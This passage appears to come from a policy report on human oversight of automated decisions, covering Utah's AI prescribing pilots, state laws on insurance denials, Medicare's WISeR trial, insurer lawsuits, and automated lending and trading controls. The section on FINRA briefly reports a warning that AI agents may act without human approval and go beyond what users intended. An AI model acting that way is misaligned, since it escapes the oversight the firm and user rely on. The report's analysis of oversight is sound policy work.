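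The state's main argument is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because patients run little more risk than they do with other online services as long as a doctor approves each renewal. But it does not answer the Board's underlying objection that a refill needs a clinician's assessment. The pilot is meant to test whether the software can work without that assessment, and later phases would remove the doctor whose approval the state cites in its defense.

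The Board also had a fair complaint about procedure. In its proposal, Doctronic presented the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and shape policy, and promised to share the results with it. But the Board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking personally, told Perrone that members were in effect informed they had no say. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme.

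In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the Board in support. It asked the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, a milder request than suspension.

The state changed course by setting up a working group with the Board, whose members now discuss new proposals with the AI office before approval. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also proposed stricter terms for Doctronic, including removing a clause in which the company disclaimed liability for malpractice.

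Some of the proposed rules would require patients to see a doctor at fixed intervals. A patient on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, all of which reduce clotting, would first get a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about day 90 and then have a medical review twice a year. Doctronic would also need current laboratory results. A patient on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter. For these drugs, the rules would meet much of the Board's objection while still letting the software handle refills between visits without a doctor's approval.

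The list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets. The office's FAQ describes these removals and the new rule on drug groups as the changes to the contract, but does not mention the schedule of visits. The slides refer to a "clarification of process on certain drugs", which may mean the state has adopted some version of the schedule.

The office was less strict about medical records. Critics wanted Doctronic to consult a patient's full record before any renewal. The office recommended that the company only encourage patients to connect their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient declines both. It feared that a requirement would exclude the people the service is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

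That is a reasonable concern, but the office's other argument is weaker. It said the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would add little. But in the same memorandum, the office describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic also on the list. For drugs like these, a full record might well change the decision.

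### Where the Doctronic pilot stands

Doctronic was still in phase one in July 2026, when the company told Perrone that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The state's FAQ, which covers the pilots added in October, does not report that this has happened. On the public record, a doctor has so far been involved every time Doctronic, the best-known case of autonomous AI prescribing, has been used to prescribe.

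The agreement was due to end in October 2026. The FAQ says any continuation is up to the office and does not announce one, so it is unclear whether the pilot is still running. If the pilot ended in October, Utah would have learned how often Doctronic's doctors agree with its software, but little about how the software performs alone.

The state has begun the third-party evaluation that its original plan lacked, but as far as it has disclosed, that review is also unfinished. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy whose criticism of that gap appears in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers. Neither the slides nor the FAQ contains any findings from the evaluation. Findings would be more useful than another monthly report from the company, especially if the evaluators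 take their own medical histories from some of the patients.

### Utah's newer pilots

Utah has approved four more healthcare pilots with similar staged reviews. Legion Health's came before the three that the state added in autumn 2026.

| Company | What the AI may do | Limits or status |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines that a patient already takes, such as common antidepressants | No controlled substances |
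| August AI | Authorise routine prescription refills | Had not begun by 8 October 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Assess acne and issue a first prescription | Adults only; creams and gels, no tablets; no severe acne |
| Expect Fitness | Assess women and design pelvic floor exercise plans | Had not begun by 8 October 2026 |

Nolla's pilot is the most significant of these because no doctor has chosen the treatment beforehand. The software assesses photographs of the patient's face and their answers to set questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can select only from treatments approved in advance. That makes it easier to test than a chatbot that can choose any treatment, and a poorly chosen acne cream will usually do less harm than the wrong heart drug.

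The pilot still depends on what patients know and disclose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, for example, but a patient may not yet know that she is pregnant. Nolla's analysis of photographs weakens the argument that its software is not a medical device under FDA rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether Nolla needed the FDA's permission before starting.

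Accounts of Nolla's review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that one doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The software then prescribes alone for 500 patients while a doctor checks its decisions daily, and after that a doctor checks a sample every week. According to the state's FAQ, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the software must reach at least 95% agreement and catch every case that its rules exclude. Weekly reviews follow, then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

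The state's version is stricter at the beginning, and it improves on Doctronic's agreement by setting a pass mark. A serious injury to a patient would also pause autonomous prescribing and send every case back to a doctor. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. As with Doctronic, how much that figure means depends on who the clinicians were and whether they saw the software's answer before giving their own.

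Demand for such permissions is growing. Utah asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 further proposals. It is also considering several permanent arrangements to replace one-off waivers. Under one, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would supervise it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police it much as it polices doctors.

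## Health insurance denials and the requirement of a human reviewer

Several US states have reached a compromise on how health insurers may automate decisions about whether to pay for treatment. Software may approve a request by itself, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to deny it.

### How an insurer decides what is necessary

American health insurance generally covers only medically necessary treatment, and insurers apply that standard through utilisation review. The best-known form is prior authorisation, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Insurers also review ongoing care, such as a nursing home stay, and bills for care already received.

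The doctor's office usually sends a diagnosis, a code for the procedure and medical notes. The insurer compares these with written criteria, which might call for six weeks of physiotherapy before back surgery. If the request meets the criteria, a nurse or a computer program can approve it. Otherwise it traditionally goes to a doctor who works for the insurer, often called a medical director.

Many members of Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) reports that these insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, or about 6%. Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials, but more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

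About 2.8 million denials therefore went unchallenged. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the share of mistakes among these denials is likely to be lower than the 80% among those appealed. But if even one in ten was a mistake, review on request left about 280,000 wrongful denials uncorrected in a year.

### The insurers' case for automation

The best argument for automation is speed. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, worry about AI denials but accept that faster reviews could get patients care sooner. Since insurers approve most requests, software could answer the simple ones within seconds and leave clinicians more time for the others.

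In 2025, insurers pledged to standardise electronic requests for prior authorisation by 2027 and to require it for fewer services, according to Undark (2026). *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists two further goals of the pledge: immediate approval of most requests by 2027, and review of every clinical denial by a medical professional.

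There is also a case for automating some denials. Unnecessary procedures can injure patients and raise everyone's premiums. A program also applies the same rule to every request, while two doctors may disagree about the same one. If a plan covers a test once a year and the patient had it last month, a doctor's review may add little.

Insurers, like lenders, have more reason to look for wrong approvals than for wrong refusals, which is the case for treating denials differently. The imbalance is greater in insurance, because a wrong denial saves the insurer money and the patient will probably not appeal. Doctors also have a financial interest, since denials reduce their income, and the California Medical Association sponsored the best-known state law on the subject. That is a reason to examine the association's arguments carefully, but it does not change insurers' incentives.

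Under this compromise, software approves the easy requests and the reviewer sees only those it did not approve, so the reviewer may come to assume that any request they receive should be denied.

### What California's law says

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the act, a software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. "Modify" would cover a program that cuts twenty physiotherapy sessions to ten.

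Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues involved, may make such a decision. That person must review and consider:

- the treating doctor's recommendation;
- the patient's medical history, where it applies;
- the patient's individual circumstances.

The act is more naturally read as allowing software to approve requests, though it does not say so expressly. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which would seem to include approvals. But that sentence refers back to a provision that restricts only denials and modifications, and the act elsewhere regulates the information on which a tool "bases its determination".

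The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state inspectors may examine it. When an insurer denies a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The insurer normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. The state can fine insurers that break these rules, and a health plan that wilfully breaks them commits a crime.

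The ban on denials by software covers only decisions about medical necessity. An insurer can still let software reject a claim because the patient's policy has lapsed, which seems reasonable. But the limit also gives insurers a reason to label medical judgments as administrative.

### How other states compare

Other states have adopted similar rules, but their wording differs in ways that could matter in court.

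| Law | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Washington SB 5395 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, and a licensed professional must make it | June 2026 |
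| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgment | July 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | AI may not be the only decision-maker, and insurers must disclose its use | October 2026 |
| Utah SB 319 | Limits AI's role, and insurers must disclose its use | January 2027 |

Texas appears to have the strictest wording, though the American Medical Association notes that its law still permits automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection. If a program summarises a patient's file and highlights reasons to refuse, and the doctor then refuses, the program has arguably made part of the decision. Washington's rule against using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial would allow this.

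Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven new laws, including Alabama's and Colorado's. The Colorado General Assembly requires insurers to tell the state how people oversee the AI, what qualifications reviewers have and whether a person must approve each denial.

Two other laws from 2026 address gaps in such rules. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Indiana no longer lets insurers rely on AI alone for "downcoding", which means paying a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. Maryland now requires insurers to report their denials every quarter, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp increase. These reports could reveal a faulty system even if a doctor signed every denial.

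### Federal limits on the state laws

Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Justice Department could use President Trump's executive order of December 2025 to challenge the state laws on insurance denials. But the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves most insurance regulation to the states, so these laws should be easier to defend than many other state laws on AI.

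Older federal laws already limit the reach of these state laws more than the order does. State insurance rules generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through a job. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 may therefore not protect Californians with either kind of coverage.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. CMS told insurers in 2024 that an algorithm may assist with these decisions, but that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care. Since January 2026, insurers have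 generally had seven days to answer a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

### Medicare's own trial

Original Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. A doctor may treat the patient without requesting authorisation, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

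CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm that a request fails Medicare's criteria before a company may refuse it. The treating doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. However, the company can dismiss a request with missing or invalid details without judging medical necessity.

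The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request, and nothing for an approval. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes how CMS audits decisions, reduces payments to companies that make inaccurate decisions, and takes back the payment if a patient wins on appeal. These safeguards weaken the incentive to refuse but don't remove it, because a company can still profit from a wrongful refusal that nobody contests and no audit catches.

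Medicare's trial of AI prior authorization started badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the trial. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that they show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, cites 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. The denial rate can't be calculated without the total number of requests, and some denied requests may have been approved after doctors resubmitted them.

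According to letters from CMS to its contractors, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter in February, some for as long as 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical faults, which it said did not affect clinical review.

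Even if that is true, requiring a clinician to review denials does not help a patient whose approval never arrives. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Hanson cautions that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

The trial has reduced the use of the procedures it covers. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*, which compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other covered services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests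 that the reviews caused the fall.

The effect weakened in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the avoided procedures were wasteful. The study also compares prior authorisation with no prior authorisation, so it does not show what the AI contributed, and clerks with a checklist might have had the same effect.

WISeR's future is uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. A House committee later approved a bill to cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

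### The cases against three insurers

Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna for letting software take the place of doctors. No court has yet decided whether they did.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to cut off care. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke a leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

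UnitedHealth says its medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota ruled that federal law barred most of the lawsuit's claims, but let two based on the insurance contract proceed. UnitedHealth had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so it may have broken the contract if software made them.

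The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors, but lets it withhold the source code. The order leaves the central question, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for later in the case. It also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account but does not show who made the decisions or whether they were wrong.

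The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 100,000 patients were denied care, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect alter rates filed with a federal regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request to represent a wider class of patients, and gave December 2027 as the date the case should be ready for trial. The court has since asked for proposals to extend the schedule,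 so it may postpone both dates.

Patients suing Humana, which also used nH Predict, make nearly identical allegations. Humana has said that it keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses AI and that only physicians make adverse decisions. The company was still defending the case in late September 2026, according to Potter.

The case against Cigna concerns PxDx, a program that checks whether Cigna covers a test or procedure for the diagnosis on the bill. If it does not, the bill goes into a batch for a doctor to deny. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs allege that these doctors did not review the claims.

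Cigna says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it speeds up payment to doctors, and that it applies only after treatment, so nobody is refused care. The last point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied may still get the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. Some of the plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken that promise by relying on PxDx.

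### When a signature counts as review

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than twelve doctors. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so the doctors may have looked closely at a few claims, but they cannot have read most of the files.

Cigna could reply that case-by-case review was unnecessary because doctors had approved the matching rule in advance. That would be a form of system-level oversight, and it may be adequate for a cheap test. But it would not satisfy a law like California's, which requires a clinician to consider the individual patient's history and circumstances.

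The state laws set different tests for the reviewer:

- *The record.* California and Washington require the reviewer to consider the patient's history, the doctor's recommendation and the individual circumstances.
- *Qualifications.* California requires competence in the clinical issues involved. Iowa's House File 2635 goes further by requiring a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications, according to the National Law Review, although only the treating doctor receives it.
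- *Independence.* Arizona's medical directors must exercise their own judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An Oklahoma bill, House Bill 3675, requires a qualified person to review each determination but does not stop them from relying on the AI's output, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*. A reviewer who agreed with the software every time could comply with it.

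California does not set a minimum time for a review. A minimum would rule out denials in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer could comply by leaving an unread file open. Regulators would learn more by checking whether reviewers opened the medical notes and how often they overruled the software. Regulators could also give a sample of files to a second clinician who had not seen the software's recommendation. Texas's insurance commissioner has the power to audit these systems and could ask for this evidence.

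Even a careful reviewer may not be free to disagree with a prediction. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, an employee could have the proper licence, read the whole record and still have a strong reason to follow the prediction. SB 1120 does not mention such targets. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the people who made these recommendations, which should help show how much freedom they had.

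## Automated decisions in lending, trading and banking

A US bank may let software refuse a loan without anyone at the bank looking at the application, whereas in California only a clinician may deny a health claim. In share trading, software sends orders to exchanges faster than anyone could read them. Regulators accept this speed and volume, but they require lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone and brokers to build limits into their systems.

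### Reasons for a refused loan

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and amended it two years later to require them to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they may ask for them. The duty is the same whether an employee or a computer made the decision.

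Lenders were already using statistical scores in the 1970s, and the regulation deals with them directly. A lender that rejects an applicant must give the principal reasons, and may not simply say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed to meet its internal standards. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender must disclose a factor that counted against the applicant even if its connection with repaying a loan is obscure, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

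With a traditional scorecard, a lender can calculate the reasons for a denial. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for length of credit history (average 45), 30 for existing debts (average 40) and 50 for income (average 45). The applicant is 25 points short on credit history and 10 short on debts, so the lender gives those two reasons. Income isn't a reason, because the applicant scored above the average.

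This works because the points add up. In a machine-learning model the factors can interact, so a short credit history might matter only for someone with large debts. Developers then have to estimate each factor's contribution, often with Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over many combinations of the others. Another technique or comparison group may rank the factors differently. A lender can therefore follow a respectable method and still send reasons that don't quite match what drove the decision.

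The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, addressed such models in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from identifying the specific reasons for their decisions. In 2023 it added that lenders may not just tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

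The circulars interpret the regulation but do not bind lenders or courts. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and announced that it would issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on firms. Lenders therefore can't rely on the two circulars to predict what the bureau will enforce. The act and the regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons, regardless of the circulars, and an applicant can sue a lender that doesn't.

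Americans who are refused credit get an explanation but, unlike Europeans, have no general federal right to have a person reconsider the decision. They can dispute a mistake in their credit report with the credit agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate, and then apply again. This doesn't help if the data were right and the model misjudged the applicant.

### Loans that no employee approves

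Upstart (2026) reports that 91% of the loans it arranged in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated, compared with 92% a year earlier. It arranged 558,014 loans that quarter, so about half a million were probably processed without its staff. The number of loans grew by half over the year while the automated share barely changed, which suggests that the remaining tenth is hard to automate.

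Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated if none of its employees had to be involved between the first request for a rate and the payment of the money. For car loans and home equity lines, which let people borrow against their house, it counts only the steps up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the lender pays out. Home lending is also much less automated. AllMind's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes the company as saying that just over a quarter of its home loans were fully automated in the first quarter. The need to check incomes and property records may explain much of that gap, so the gap isn't good evidence that Upstart wants people to decide the larger loans.

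At Upstart, 19.7% of requests for a rate ended in a loan. The rest include people whom the software refused, people who disliked the offer and people who borrowed elsewhere, and Upstart does not separate these groups in its results. Since Upstart automates nine approvals in ten, it probably automates most of its refusals too.

Upstart also plans to open its own national bank. According to Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, this bank will become the main originator of Upstart's loans, replacing the partner banks that are now the lenders of record. AlphaSense's *Upstart Holdings Inc Earnings* (2026) gives early 2027 as the opening date, if regulators give their remaining approvals. Loans made by Upstart's own bank will not go through a partner bank, whose staff might otherwise review them.

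### The case against Earnest

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over the models it used to judge applicants. One input was the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that using this rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The state also objected to some of the company's refusal notices.

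An underwriter reviewing one file at a time would probably not have noticed the problem with the college default rate. Each refusal would have looked sensible, since the applicant had attended a college whose students often default. The problem appears only when someone compares results across thousands of applicants.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. If so, the software had learned from the kind of judgment that human review is supposed to add. A model trained this way can keep repeating underwriters' poor decisions for years after the lender stops using underwriters.

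The settlement requires Earnest to adopt written policies for its models, control the risk of unfair lending and report to the attorney general. These are forms of system-level oversight, and the state did not demand that a person approve each refusal. Because the case was settled, no court tested the allegations.

States may have to bring more of these cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group. Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, but a lender whose model uses college default rates may not intend to discriminate.

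### Trading limits that act before the order

Trading firms automated earlier and more completely than lenders. Under rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to a US exchange must have automatic controls that check each order before it goes out. The controls must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones.

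The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers trade through their exchange connections without any checks. A broker must now keep the controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply, but the rule does not require anyone to approve orders.

The loss at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows why the limits have to be automatic. Knight was one of the largest traders of US shares, and it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later described what happened:

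1. Knight was installing code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function, called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.
2. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.
3. After the market opened, customers' orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Knight had earlier moved the code that told the function when an order was complete, so it kept sending new ones.
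4. Looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg then started on those as well.
5. By the time they stopped it, 212 small customer orders had produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with billions of dollars in shares it didn't want.

Knight had people watching, but live monitoring failed there much as it did at Three Mile Island. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk relied entirely on staff to notice a problem and raised no automatic alarm about the firm's exposure. An internal system also sent 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

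Rule 15c3-5 was already in force. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. In 2013 the SEC brought its first case under the rule and fined Knight $12 million.

In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The system displayed 711 warnings in a pop-up but let the trader dismiss it without reading them all. An automatic block stopped $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million, partly because it had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

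Automatic limits suit trading because a firm can set numerical limits on order size and price in advance. Wrongful loan refusals are harder to stop this way because they have no abnormal size or price, and the system cannot distinguish them from correct refusals. A bank could set an alarm for a sudden jump in its refusal rate, which would catch a fault like Knight's but not a model that had been slightly unfair since its first day.

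### Supervising an AI agent at a broker

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers, applies its ordinary supervision rule to AI. Rule 3110 has no exception for decisions that software makes. It requires a firm to have a system for supervising its business and to have a qualified principal review its transactions. FINRA lets firms base that review on risk, so the principal need not examine every trade in detail.

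Since 2017, FINRA has also required the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm, and those who supervise that work day to day, to pass an exam and register as securities traders. This licensing resembles Bressman's proposal to license medical AI, except that the developer holds the licence. The licence still carries a threat, because a person can lose it. But the developer of an algorithm that learns from data may know much less about what it will do next than someone who writes a fixed set of trading rules.

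AI agents are a newer concern. In a December 2025 report, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that it is hard to trace how they reached an outcome. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, restrict what agents can access, and keep a record of their actions. These suggestions are not binding, but a firm whose agent makes unsuitable trades would still have to show that its supervision was reasonable under FINRA Rule 3110.

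### What federal bank examiners look for

From 2011, banks followed federal guidance that called for testing statistical models before use, having independent staff challenge them and monitoring their results. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the broad principles of testing, validation and governance but makes them considerably less demanding in practice.

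The new guidance leaves out generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a change for banks, which had long treated the 2011 version as close to mandatory. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which included how banks should track employees who overrode a score.

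Upstart's planned bank would fall far below the $30 billion threshold, since Upstart's total assets were about $3.2 billion in June 2026. However, the OCC adds that the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models, which describes a bank built around an AI credit model rather well. This bank too could ignore the guidance without being criticized for that alone.

Some bankers and commentators saw the exclusion of newer AI as a problem. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that banks must work out for themselves how to handle agents. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have a duty to address the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, says examiners have some tools they can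 use in the meantime.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. "Super intelligence" is a new official name for AI, taken from an executive order, and it covers even modest software. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

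The framework groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This principle seems right, and it corrects a common habit of worrying most about the most advanced system.

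Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the framework distinguishes case-by-case human review from live monitoring. A bank may choose between them based on the consequences of an error, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how many decisions the system makes. Under the framework, anyone who monitors a system should have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

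Those factors can conflict. Suppose an AI agent interviews loan applicants and refuses 10,000 of them a month. The volume favours monitoring, since approving each refusal would take a large staff. But a refusal can matter a great deal to the applicant, which favours having a person approve each one. The bank can reverse a refusal, but only if somebody discovers that it was wrong. Under the framework, the bank decides how to weigh these factors, and an examiner could reasonably accept either arrangement.

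The framework imposes no requirements on banks, and almost all its recommendations are things a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners can still use it to decide what to ask, and a bank that can't say who is able to stop its lending agent will find the examination difficult. Whether examiners then take action depends on the agencies' wider policy. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that in August the OCC and the FDIC directed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Wrongly refusing creditworthy people may cost a bank too little to count as a material risk. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision also wants to supervise low-risk uses of AI less strictly.

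### The states' playbook

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Their share of lending is smaller because the very largest banks are national banks, which the OCC supervises. In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group published a playbook with the questions examiners may ask about AI, the documents they may request and a method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The playbook covers generative AI, which the federal guidance issued in April had left out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

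A playbook of this kind lists what a small bank should have ready, which may be more useful than general principles. But examiners are not required to use it, and each state decides how much weight to give it. Some states have gone further on their own. Grant Thornton's *Why financial service providers need an AI systems program* (2026) describes a Michigan bulletin of January 2026 that sets detailed expectations for governance, risk management and oversight of AI. Michigan also reminded lenders that using AI does not excuse them from the state's civil rights law.

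### Britain's named managers

British regulators rely more on personal responsibility. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament concluded that senior bankers had too often escaped blame because nobody could establish who was in charge of what. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, requires a regulator to approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities.

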